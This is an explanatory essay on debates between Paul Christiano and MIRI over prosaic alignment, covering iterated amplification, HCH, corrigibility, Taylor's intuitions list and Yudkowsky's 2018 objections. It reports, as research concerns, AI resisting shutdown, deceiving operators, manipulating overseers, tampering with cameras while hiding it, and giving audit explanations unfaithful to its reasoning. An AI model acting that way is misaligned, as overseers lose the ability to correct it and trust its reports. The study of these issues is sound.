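# Public disagreements between prosaic alignment researchers and MIRI, and what readers learned from them

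## The two groups, their disagreement and the terms they use

Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI that engineers build by scaling up known machine-learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Aligning an AI here means getting it to try to do what its operators want. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), coined the term "prosaic alignment" and became the approach's best-known defender. Its best-known critics work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. They doubt that anyone can align such systems in time. Since the mid-2010s the two groups have argued about this publicly in annotated objections, comment threads and chat transcripts, and many newcomers learned the field by reading these exchanges.

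Both groups think AI could go catastrophically wrong, but they disagree about how likely that is and what would prevent it. In August 2019 Christiano estimated the damage from failed alignment at about 10% of the expected value of the future, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview published by the research group AI Impacts. He called the number made up and said it would be higher if AI came soon. He also thought it was lower than the estimate of everyone at MIRI and higher than that of almost everyone else in the world. He was relatively optimistic because he saw several separate ways that catastrophe might be avoided: the problem might turn out not to exist, people might cope with it by trying, researchers might solve it on paper beforehand (he gave that at least one chance in three), or developers might decline to build something they knew would ruin them.

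Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI's researchers thought aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible and that his proposals merely hid the core difficulty. He was not yet convinced that a deep core difficulty existed. The two sides also had different goals. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, and a safe AI with very narrow capabilities might be enough to achieve that. Christiano wanted aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI, and he would count it a success to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans had been. This account of MIRI's views is Christiano's, and he said that debating with MIRI had not got them very far.

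### The people

Besides Christiano and Yudkowsky, three people appear often in these disagreements. Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and often argues alongside Yudkowsky. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned Yudkowsky at length in the 2021 conversation on alignment difficulty. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarized new research, and in many of the threads he restates what someone else meant.

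Neither group is uniform, and researchers have worked together across the two groups and moved between them. Christiano wrote papers on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky before either was known for opposing the other. Buck Shlegeris co-wrote the first experimental paper on Christiano's main proposal while at OpenAI, then worked at MIRI, and later led Redwood Research, which does prosaic safety work. Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to the AI company Anthropic. When the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Christiano, he was also on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people break up hard tasks, and advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. His research has since moved on from the idea debated in 2018. Recent work at ARC includes an algorithm that estimates a small neural network's average output from its weights, with less computation than running the network on random inputs.

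### Iterated distillation and amplification

Training a machine-learning system requires a way to judge how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably grade an economic policy or a plan to defend a huge computer network when the system proposes it. Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as a way to build up a training signal for such tasks.

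Capability amplification means building a more capable system out of copies of a weak, trusted agent. For example, a city official who must decide whether to replace a bridge might have an AI assistant of modest ability and run ten copies of it. She gives each copy a smaller question, such as what the inspection reports show about the deck or what a year's closure would cost the bus company, then reads the ten answers and decides. Together, she and the copies can do more than any one copy could, though they are slow and expensive. In the next step, distillation, engineers train a single new model to produce, in one go, the answer that the whole arrangement would have produced. The new model replaces the ten old copies, and the official begins again with better help.

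Write $H$ for the human and $A_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds. The scheme is then

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}^H(A_n)).$$

Suppose $A_0$ answers as well as the official would after an hour's thought, and suppose distillation loses nothing. If $N_n$ is the number of hours of human thought that $A_n$ stands in for, then $N_{n+1} = 1 + 10N_n$, which gives 1, 11, 111 and, after six rounds, 1,111,111 hours, or more than five centuries of full-time work. Both assumptions are generous. The work is also divided into separate pieces, so the hours are useful only if the question can be broken up that way.

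In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model began by answering at random. The questioner could solve the easiest questions unaided, the model learned to copy those answers, and the questioner could then use the model to solve slightly harder questions. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of a human, so, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the experiments did not test whether humans can split up the real questions that matter.

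A closer precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano described how the program picks each move with 1,600 steps of search, guided by a network's estimates, and how DeepMind trained that network to predict the outcome of the search directly. The search amplifies the network, and the training distils the search. The analogy fails in one important way. A game of Go has a winner, and that result corrects the program's mistakes. IDA has no direct training signal to start from and has to build one, as OpenAI explained in its own account of the method. What counts as a good answer is defined only by how the human combines the parts.

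Much of the assurance that the result will be aligned is supposed to come from informed oversight, in which a stronger trusted system judges a weaker one with some access to how the weaker one reached its output. Each distilled model is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified system that trains it, so the amplified system can audit it, rarely and at random but thoroughly, and penalise any sign of subversion very heavily. Many readers assumed instead that Christiano expected the result to be aligned because each model copies a trustworthy one. Alex Zhu (2018) called this a common misconception in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable statement of his views. Copying loses detail, and a hundred rounds of it might lose a great deal.

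Zhu conceded that the explanations a model gives under audit are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced its action, but he expected honesty to be the easiest way for the model to earn reward. He also listed worst-case guarantees, legible cognition and safe amplification among the open problems, and judged the agenda "not very close" to completion. He thought some of those problems might require substantial progress on MIRI-style research. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to capability amplification, and Christiano's replies, concern these same problems.

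### HCH, the idealised limit

Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes the limit of this process if the rounds never stopped and distillation were perfect. A man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as he would if he too had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. If $\text{HCH}_0$ is Hugh answering alone, and $\text{HCH}_n$ is Hugh answering with $\text{HCH}_{n-1}$ available to consult, then HCH is the limit as $n$ grows, which no finite amount of training reaches.

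In weak HCH the copies can only ask and answer questions. In strong HCH they can also message one another directly, and can read and write a shared external memory. The difference matters for tasks that need accumulated knowledge. Zhu considered a tree of people who know no calculus and must design a rocket. He found it hard to see how they would manage under weak HCH, but under strong HCH the knowledge could build up in the shared memory as each person did a small piece of work on it. Strong HCH can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. By 2018 Christiano meant the strong version whenever he wrote "HCH", while most readers had the weak one in mind, and this alone caused many misunderstandings.

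Amplification uses an actual small tree, made up of one questioner and some copies, but distillation discards it, so HCH does not describe how the trained model works. Christiano and colleagues expected the model to find answers in its own way, possibly treating the problem as a whole, because solving every part separately would be wasteful. According to Zhu, no single agent at any stage of IDA thinks like HCH, and even the boxes in the tree should hold cautious AI assistants, not people. Someone could therefore accept that a vast tree of careful reasoners would give safe and useful answers but reject the claim that a network trained to match such answers would be safe too, so the two claims need separate defences.

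### Corrigibility, takeoff speed and cruxes

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and to help its overseers stay in control. The two sides use the word somewhat differently. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues applied it to an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown or alteration. As a test case, they looked for a mathematical goal that would make an agent obey an off-switch without trying to block or press it, and found none that met all their conditions. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) used the word more broadly, to include keeping overseers informed and helping them find mistakes in the AI's design. He expected an AI that serves its overseer's short-term preferences to be corrigible without special machinery. It would turn off when the button was pressed because the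 overseer would prefer that. He also thought corrigibility formed a "broad basin of attraction", in which small errors shrink because an AI that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like the error corrected. Yudkowsky shared the intuition that corrigibility might have a simple core. But according to Christiano, Yudkowsky would not rely on that core unless people could formalise it and check it themselves, since an AI that seemed corrigible while weak might behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it was more intelligent.

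Takeoff speed is how fast, and how smoothly, AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be far faster than any growth in history. Takeoff speed matters for alignment because it affects whether researchers can safely learn from real systems. In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that he would learn a lot from watching whether such systems became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight. A gradual takeoff would provide that evidence while systems are too weak to do irreparable harm, but in an abrupt one, the first really informative failure may itself be irreparable.

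A crux is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Many disputed claims are not cruxes. Interviewers for AI Impacts asked Christiano what he would think if he learned that prosaic AI was nearly impossible to align. He replied that he would still be less pessimistic than MIRI, because people who understood the danger might not build it. To come close to MIRI's view, he would also have to believe that no better evidence of the impossibility would ever emerge to persuade them. Whether corrigibility can be learned looks much more like a crux, at least for his own agenda. Zhu reported that if corrigibility proved impossible to learn safely, or fragile once learned, Christiano would become far more pessimistic about the whole programme.

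### Where they argued

In an earlier debate in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether a single AI project could suddenly surpass the rest of the world. Later arguments took place across several sites, and the kind of record that survives differs from site to site.

Christiano developed IDA, HCH and his version of corrigibility on his own blog, *AI Alignment*, from the mid-2010s. The posts are short and exploratory (he opened *Corrigibility* with the warning "rambling"). They record his ideas at the time of writing and have few replies from MIRI. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI set up in 2015, hosted technical notes by a small group of researchers, including Christiano. It is the best record of how the two sides talked when they expected only specialists to read what they wrote.

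In 2018 the Alignment Forum took over that role. Its members cross-post to LessWrong, the larger discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where anyone with an account can comment. Christiano reposted his older essays there, and most later readers first read them in that form, with years of objections underneath and a list of posts that link back. The list under *Corrigibility* runs to July 2026. These pages keep the replies, the vote counts and often the corrections, but not everything that came before them. Zhu, for instance, noted that earlier drafts of his FAQ contained serious errors that Christiano had asked him to fix. The published version shows only the corrected text, so its readers can't see what a careful, sympathetic outsider had misunderstood.

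### What readers took away

We can then ask whether the exchanges taught readers where the groups actually disagree, and whether the exchanges led readers to pick a side instead of reasoning for themselves.

A reader's report of feeling less confused is weak evidence of learning, because a clear account of a wrong view produces the same feeling. Better evidence would come from an ideological Turing test, in which someone states an opponent's view so well that the people who hold it accept the statement as their own. Summaries that Christiano or Yudkowsky read and approved or corrected come close to this. Comparing the cruxes readers named before and after an exchange would also give better evidence.

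Readers who pick a side may do so from an inside view, a conclusion reached by their own reasoning about the mechanism, or from deference, which is adopting a conclusion because of who holds it. A changed opinion fits either. It would suggest deference if readers could not say which step of an argument moved them, or if their opinions shifted when they learned the author's name. Readers who accept all of one camp's views, including those on takeoff speed and corrigibility, are harder to interpret, since someone could reason their way to both. One commenter on Zhu's FAQ recalled that it was the first text to make Christiano's agenda clear as a whole, and that it had helped bring them to work on it. The commenter might have understood an argument and acted on it, or might have joined the side that had the better explainer. It would help to know whether they could also have stated Yudkowsky's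 case against the agenda.

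## An early account of both sides by a MIRI researcher

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, tried to state both positions in one post. She wrote that the two sides had long disagreed about whether to work on "messy" or "principled" AI. Messy AI comes from gradient descent (training by many small adjustments that reduce a network's errors) or brute-force search, and nobody designs how it reasons. Principled AI would run on a theory of reasoning that its builders understand, something like Bayesian probability theory. Christiano wanted to align the messy kind, while MIRI wanted to develop the principled kind.

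Taylor had published the post by 16 February 2017, when MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) referred back to what is almost certainly the same text. She wrote it no earlier than about the start of 2016, because she relies on ALBA, a forerunner of IDA that MIRI (2016) listed in March 2016 as a new proposal by Christiano.

She knew both programmes well. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a MIRI paper on which she was first author, surveyed eight research areas for aligning systems that learn. Christiano had begun with MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning.

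Taylor put "MIRI" in quotation marks because the institute's researchers held differing views. She used the word for some combination of the views of three MIRI researchers, Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. She thought their views were similar enough to treat together, and they were also what most people meant by the MIRI view.

She listed eighteen intuitions instead of comparing research plans because she expected people to agree more easily on whether a single intuition is compelling. Both sides shared the first four: that a highly intelligent agent can have a silly goal, that advanced agents will by default gather resources and deceive their operators, that the highest-scoring outcome of a sensible-looking objective is usually strange and bad, and that a patch for one such failure tends to produce another.

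### The case for principled AI

The MIRI side of the list starts with the idea that people who are confused about something can often resolve the confusion by working out which mental algorithm produces it. Taylor called such explanations cognitive reductions and gave the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of free will as an example. She thought most AI research avoids the work of finding them. For instance, if engineers train a neural network to predict mathematical results, they leave the network to learn how to handle uncertainty about logic, and nobody understands the problem any better.

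Someone who found the reduction could build an AI from it. Taylor's example was minimax, a game-playing algorithm which picks the move that leaves a player best off against the opponent's best reply. Minimax is an idealised version of what a person does when playing chess. The builders of such a program know why it makes a move because they can imagine going through the same steps themselves. Taylor thought the same might be possible for intelligence in general. If an AI approximated an idealised human way of thinking, its builders would have a reason to expect it to be aligned.

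The conclusion depends most on the next step. Builders who have not resolved their confusion need some other reason to believe their AI is aligned, and Taylor wrote that it is hard to imagine what that could be. Without this step, principled AI would be attractive but optional. It is also the weakest step, because it relies on inferring that no such reason exists from the difficulty of thinking of one. Informed oversight is Christiano's attempt to provide such a reason.

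The boundary between the two kinds of AI is less sharp than the names suggest. In a follow-up essay on MIRI's research, Taylor separated a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which by default they don't. In DeepMind's AlphaGo, the tree search, self-play and gradient descent are top-level, while what happens inside the trained networks is subsystem reasoning. MIRI's side could also accept messy components if the builders heavily restricted those components' capabilities.

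### The case for messy AI

Christiano's side starts from his experience that problems in technical research usually turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a good reason. Taylor gave an example from statistics, where mathematicians can often prove that a model will do well if it meets the same kind of data in use as in training. They can't prove this if the two kinds of data are distinguishable, because nothing in the training data separates a model that will generalise from one that won't. She allowed one exception, the class of problems called NP-complete, for which nobody has found either a fast method or a proof that none exists.

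If alignment follows the usual pattern, it makes sense to attempt the full solution until something fundamental blocks it. The full solution means taking whatever makes an unaligned AI competent and building an aligned one that works for the same reason. If the unaligned AI works because gradient descent finds weights that score well on a proxy for competence, researchers should look for weights that score well on a proxy for competence and alignment together. Safety researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to outpace the rest of the field with techniques of their own.

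Taylor said that Christiano's approach looks optimistic partly because he was following this procedure. Someone who tries the most ambitious version of a plan to learn where it breaks doesn't necessarily believe it will work. A proof that it can't work would also be useful, since it could help persuade developers that they must coordinate.

Three further intuitions explain why the plan might succeed. First, an AI could serve a person's narrow values, roughly what that person wants now, before anyone solves the deep questions about ideal agents that occupied MIRI. People want things even though they may not have a consistent decision theory either. Second, Taylor wrote that $X$ amount of human labour might robustly oversee something like $X^{3/2}$ of AI labour. At that rate, 10,000 hours of human work would cover a million hours of AI work, so an overseer could spend a day checking a decision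 that took the AI one second, as long as she checked few of them. Third, AI systems she already trusts could help her check, as in IDA. ALBA was the worked-out version of this bootstrapping.

The last item on the list, that good reasoning may be as messy as biology, is the most direct argument against MIRI's position. Biology has a few large principles, such as evolution, and a vast amount of detail that no simple rule captures. Taylor counted the success of deep learning as evidence for this view, since learning has usually been the best way for a machine to acquire rules of reasoning.

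### Where Taylor placed herself

Taylor found all eighteen intuitions at least somewhat compelling. The one she thought particularly important, and on which the sides largely agreed, was that simple rules of reasoning seem to carry over from tasks where feedback is easy to get to tasks where it isn't. An aligned AI would need such rules to keep up with its rivals. She counted feedback as easy to get if a person could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. People make sound judgements even without such feedback, as astronomers do about distant galaxies, which suggests that the rules do carry over.

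The danger lies in how one finds them. Suppose engineers search for a short program that does well on many test tasks and then use it in the real world. One short program simulates a universe, waits for a civilisation to evolve there and take control of an output channel, and passes on whatever that civilisation sends. The civilisation could do well on the tests for its own purposes. In an explanation under the post, the estimated chance that the search would produce an unaligned AI in this way was more than one in a billion, which is small but not negligible when the search is that broad. Christiano mostly agreed about the problem and favoured MIRI-style research on it, though he would have done that research differently. Taylor called this convergence "a great deal of progress" and suggested that the two research programmes might fit together, since MIRI's could find an ideal but impossibly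 slow method that something like ALBA could then turn into a practical system.

She remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach and pessimistic about the alternatives to it. If it failed, she expected the reason to be that it required a competitive aligned counterpart for every powerful kind of unaligned AI ($\forall U\,\exists A$). MIRI needed only one good system ($\exists A$), which may be far easier to find.

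Not everyone at MIRI aimed only at the easier target, though. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, found the same two quantifiers in the case for MIRI's own research. One argument is that the research would produce a theory good enough to build at least one AI that people understand. Another is that it would produce a theory that predicts how any AI will behave, including a messy one that someone else trained. Under the second argument, MIRI would face a "for all" requirement as demanding as Christiano's.

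### The replies

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, replied that he was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted that aligned AI could match unaligned AI, let alone beat it, because human values add complexity that makes a system harder to design, maintain and secure. He also thought people know almost nothing about how philosophical progress happens, and so can't count on working out what they really value while powerful AIs argue with them. He wanted both programmes to continue while people also pursued other approaches, especially ones that would succeed under different conditions.

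Dai then disputed the premise that the problem has either a solution or a clear obstruction. He argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody will prove them impossible. They will just take longer to build, for many messy reasons. A result about one technique would rule out only a tiny part of the possibilities.

Christiano answered that he was looking for a way to transform any AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work. When Dai said that no such transformation could exist, Christiano conceded that requiring a fixed amount was too strong. He asked instead for a recipe for each research programme, with the extra work growing more slowly than the effort put into the programme itself. Dai pointed out that two techniques might each have a recipe while their combination had none. Christiano proposed to solve the first, then the second,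 then the combination, and hoped to find general ideas along the way. He also named a case he might not be able to solve, a system that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation they would rate highest. He wrote that this could well be an insurmountable obstruction, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

They also disagreed about how much Dai's worry should change anyone's priorities. Christiano put his view in a rough model. Let $P_1$ be the chance that humanity learns to coordinate before AI arrives that would be catastrophic without alignment, and $P_2$ the chance that it does so before the next comparable danger, such as a destructive technology or a philosophical mistake. If there is no next danger, solving alignment is worth $1-P_1$. If there is one, it is worth $P_2-P_1$. Christiano argued that

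$$P_2-P_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P_1),$$

so that Dai's worry could at most halve the value of alignment work. With $P_1=0.2$ and $P_2=0.6$, for example, the value drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Dai thought Christiano had put the chance of coordinating in time far too high. He added that the two dangers differ in kind. Most unaligned AIs would help to prevent a destructive technology, since it threatens them too, but they would gain from a philosophical problem that forced aligned AIs to wait for slow human advice. Dai seems right about that difference, and Christiano's model leaves it out.

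Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, rejected the choice between messy and principled AI. She argued that what matters is having a mathematical definition of aligned AI and a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that a given algorithm meets it. Someone, apparently Taylor, agreed in a reply that the original question now looked like a false dichotomy and that the actual disagreement was hard to identify. It might be about whether to make aligned versions of the algorithms everyone else uses or to invent new ones. Christiano did not accept Kosoy's standard of proof. He could imagine an AI whose intelligence comes only from imitating people, and thought it might not be alarming even without new theory. A commenter objected that such an AI would be merely human and so would not solve the problem.

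### The earlier thread on stable self-improvement

Around 2014 or 2015, Christiano and Fallenstein had discussed a narrower question directly. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano described what he took to be a main focus of MIRI's work, which was how to build an agent that is willing to rewrite itself and will very probably keep the same goal afterwards. The logical difficulty is that an agent cannot formally believe that everything it believes is true, so it is unclear why it should trust a successor that reasons as it does, or even its own future self.

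Christiano doubted that this was a separate, very hard problem once people had built one AI that does what they want, since that AI could design the next one. He argued that the plan would fail only if the AI understood why it was so capable but could not understand why it was motivated to do the right thing, even though it wanted to find out and had people who could explain.

Fallenstein replied that the main disagreement came earlier, over whether anyone can get a first system that is both powerful enough for this plan and *knowably* aligned. A system that merely happened to be aligned would not be enough, because nobody would have grounds for trusting it with its successor. This question is closer to a crux than the contrast between messy and principled AI. MIRI would lose much of its reason for insisting on a theory if people could verify a trained network's motives. Without that ability,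 Christiano's helpful first AI would be unavailable when he needed it.

In a longer reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein reported shifting significantly towards a plan much like Christiano's after reading his post and talking with Yudkowsky and Soares. Under this plan, people would create an agent with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy, let it improve itself tens of times, and have the improved agent devise a way of making decisions that was reliable enough for much faster growth. Fallenstein had at first thought that such a starting agent was probably too difficult to create.

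### One author for both sides

Taylor numbered the intuitions, which lets a reader accept one and reject the next. She had talked with all the main participants, and Soares confirmed that the intuitions on MIRI's side resembled some of his main ones. She also improved the text. One commenter could not follow her point about simple rules of reasoning and quoted a sentence that no longer appears in the post.

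But she admitted that she did not quite understand Christiano's approach to the problem she rated so highly, and she had to guess why MIRI was wary of narrow values. Her list gives reasons for each programme but hardly any objections to either. Soares's concern that Christiano's kind of AI might need to be good at predicting people doing work as complex as research appears only second-hand, in a comment. Someone who read only the post could conclude that the two sides differed mainly in taste.

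Dai's first comment shows how easily an outsider could lose track of MIRI's plans. He assumed that MIRI still hoped to have its first powerful AI work out what humanity would want on reflection, a plan known as coherent extrapolated volition. Someone corrected him, replying that Yudkowsky now preferred a first AI with a limited task. Dai had noticed the change but forgotten it, and he said that Yudkowsky had never written down his reasons. He added that if the plan was to buy time, he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought.

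More discussion did not quickly clear this up. In 2019 AI Impacts still described many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise, and in 2022 Rice and Manheim found that the public discussion of MIRI's agenda left it unclear what people disagreed about. Dai later suggested that Christiano's approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it, since it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their criticisms.

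## Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to capability amplification, with Christiano's replies

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky made the objections to Christiano's side that Taylor's list had mostly left out. He wrote it on 16 March as a summary of his own view of ALBA and IDA and published it almost unedited. Christiano's comments appear in the text, each directly below the passage it answers. MIRI also posted the exchange on its blog.

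Yudkowsky began by saying that he did not claim he could pass Christiano's ideological Turing test, and that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding of the proposal. In an overall comment, Christiano called all the difficulties legitimate. He largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them, but not his account of what Christiano now believed. Much of the text relies on Yudkowsky's memory of their conversations, and Christiano had since lost faith in at least one idea from those conversations.

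Yudkowsky's general complaint was that the proposal had too many free variables. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer would deal with that one, but Yudkowsky thought it made some other difficulty worse. He could see no single version of the proposal in which everything worked at once. Inline replies are a poor way to answer this complaint because each one deals only with the passage above it, and readers have to check whether the replies fit together.

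### Aligned parts and the whole they make up

In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces fluent Chinese answers by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky held that the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the man does not. If the room wrote a restaurant order, the man could not make it reflect his own taste in food. Yudkowsky argued that, similarly, a computation does not become good because good people carry out its steps. Letting those people depart from the rules would not help, because they could not tell what the computation was for.

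Yudkowsky thought this applied to amplification. He had once pressed Christiano on what a large group of agents would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, an agent's alignment covers only what the agent understands, so if the group understands something that no member does, the group doesn't inherit the members' alignment. He therefore thought the scheme needed some narrower assumption that was true, and he didn't know which one Christiano had in mind.

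Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He thought systems become unaligned because of specific optimization pressures, in which something in the system selects strongly for an outcome nobody intended. He planned to build weak agents that contain no such process, combine them into a more capable system without introducing one, and repeat.

This supplies a narrower assumption and answers the objection in its simplest form. But it is hard to apply, because Christiano listed better understanding which forms of optimization cause trouble as one of his own unsolved problems. Yudkowsky also had a test case for it, in which a large enough bureaucracy might in effect run an evolutionary search for whatever makes its members register approval. The search would produce something much cleverer than the members, which he expected to manipulate them. Christiano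 agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization in this way, and that amplification works only if the group can become more capable without doing so. He thought their real disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be split into parts.

### Inventing Hessian-free optimization in a day

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a system like his could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses both the slope of the error and the rates at which that slope changes. For a network with a million weights, a full table of those rates (the Hessian matrix) would have a trillion entries, and the method avoids writing it out. Yudkowsky imagined clever agents that start out knowing only arithmetic and can each get as far as algebra before being shut down at the end of the day. He asked how a series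 of such agents could invent the method, unless they were merely operating a program that they did not understand.

Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimization was already out of date. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design, whereas people can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. He compared the agents' role to that of an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

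Yudkowsky added that amplification can't take an agent beyond what it could eventually reach by itself. Suppose a network plays Go and chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs. Engineers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, let it run for another 200, and train again. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, so will its successors, and there is no outside score to show whether they are getting better or worse. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because each game has a winner, which provides an outside score.

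Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers even if each had little time. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person could run for only a day, since month-long runs would yield too few training examples, and the agents might start out less intelligent than an average human. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

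Christiano proposed an experiment in response to the example of Hessian-free optimization. He could not use the example itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought he could demonstrate something that seemed harder to him, but he did not understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to know what Yudkowsky would consider harder.

That did not answer the objection, but it made it a question that evidence could settle. Zhu's rocket example suggested that agents with a shared memory could leave a calculus textbook for later agents. The textbook helps only if a later agent can learn enough of it in a day and still have time to add something, or if the agents can use the knowledge without any one of them holding all of it. The toy experiments that Christiano and colleagues published later in 2018 did not test this. A forecast in the post's comments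 that good demonstrations would arrive within one or two years had not come true two years later.

### Getting X and only X

Yudkowsky's third difficulty arises in standard machine learning, and he raised it partly to explain what he admired in Christiano's idea. Suppose engineers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can check that each program solves the cube and score it by the number of moves. But a program with a perfect score might also manipulate the computer's memory so that it transmits mobile-phone signals. The engineers can easily score X, solving the cube, but no simple score measures whether a program was optimized for X and nothing else. Yudkowsky thought this would put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would first have to solve new basic problems while a careless team could train on the score for X straight away. He found it extremely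 plausible that difficulties of this general kind would add two years to the work.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem completely, because its outputs would have only the properties of that person's outputs. Yudkowsky said he would trust Christiano with the keys to the universe and expect to get them back. He said Christiano's thinking continued to excite him because it offered such a genuinely different viewpoint.

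Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would work, but he thought it implausible and was not relying on it. He planned to deal with the problem in two steps. One was informed oversight, which would have to detect when an agent chose an action in order to bring about some bad consequence. The overseer might be able to do this if the agent shared weights with a second agent trained to explain the first agent's behavior. The other step dealt with rare failures. Researchers would look for situations in which an agent is especially likely to behave badly, prove that it won't, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

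He also corrected the description of the problem. He wrote that training optimizes the agent only for X but may produce an agent that itself pursues Y, so the agent's actions end up optimized for both. This explains why he wanted to look inside the agent. The overseer would learn more about X from a better test of the program, but Y comes from the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

Christiano's reply shows that Yudkowsky had attacked a plan Christiano didn't hold, but also that the real plan depends on two unsolved problems, informed oversight and reliability. Christiano called both hard and saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". No one in the exchange stated a clearer crux, but Yudkowsky didn't address it there, since nearly all his arguments concern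 imitation and the combining of small agents.

Christiano's division of the problem was still in use in 2022, when Daniel Ziegler used it to explain his own research in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler credited Christiano with splitting alignment into the difficulty of overseeing a system and the need to avoid catastrophic failures. Progress on oversight was slower. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) still described a closely related problem as open. In its example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. The model has information about the tampering, but nobody has a reliable way to make it report that information.

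Work on rare failures reached the experimental stage. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Shlegeris and his co-authors took a classifier meant to block text in which somebody gets injured. They searched for text it wrongly let through, partly with a tool that helped human testers, and trained the classifier on the failures they found. A reader can recognise such a failure from the text. The hidden phone signal is a harder case because someone who only watches the program solve a cube would see nothing wrong.

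### Exact and inexact imitation

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to write a Go program whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than to write one that beats him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all the calculator's abilities on top of their own. He concluded that an AI that could pass a strict Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human, would probably be smarter than any person alive.

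This causes two problems for a safety plan based on exact imitation. Other developers could build dangerous AI well before anyone could build the imitator, and the imitator would itself be an unaligned superintelligence when people first needed to rely on it.

If the imitation is inexact, everything depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky considered three possibilities:

- The outputs are close to the person's by some numerical measure of distance. He expected the guarantee to disappear quickly, because a clever adversary can do great harm with small changes.
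- The AI behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, and its makers know that this is the only difference. He thought the guarantee would then be fairly good.
- Nobody can tell the AI from a human. This gives no protection against any harm that a human can't detect, and he thought such harms included a great many lethal ones.

Christiano fully agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation, but he argued that an imitator could be much less intelligent than the original without being unaligned. If informed oversight and reliability worked, engineers could train imitators that made many mistakes but contained no problematic optimization. Amplification would then have to cope with the mistakes.

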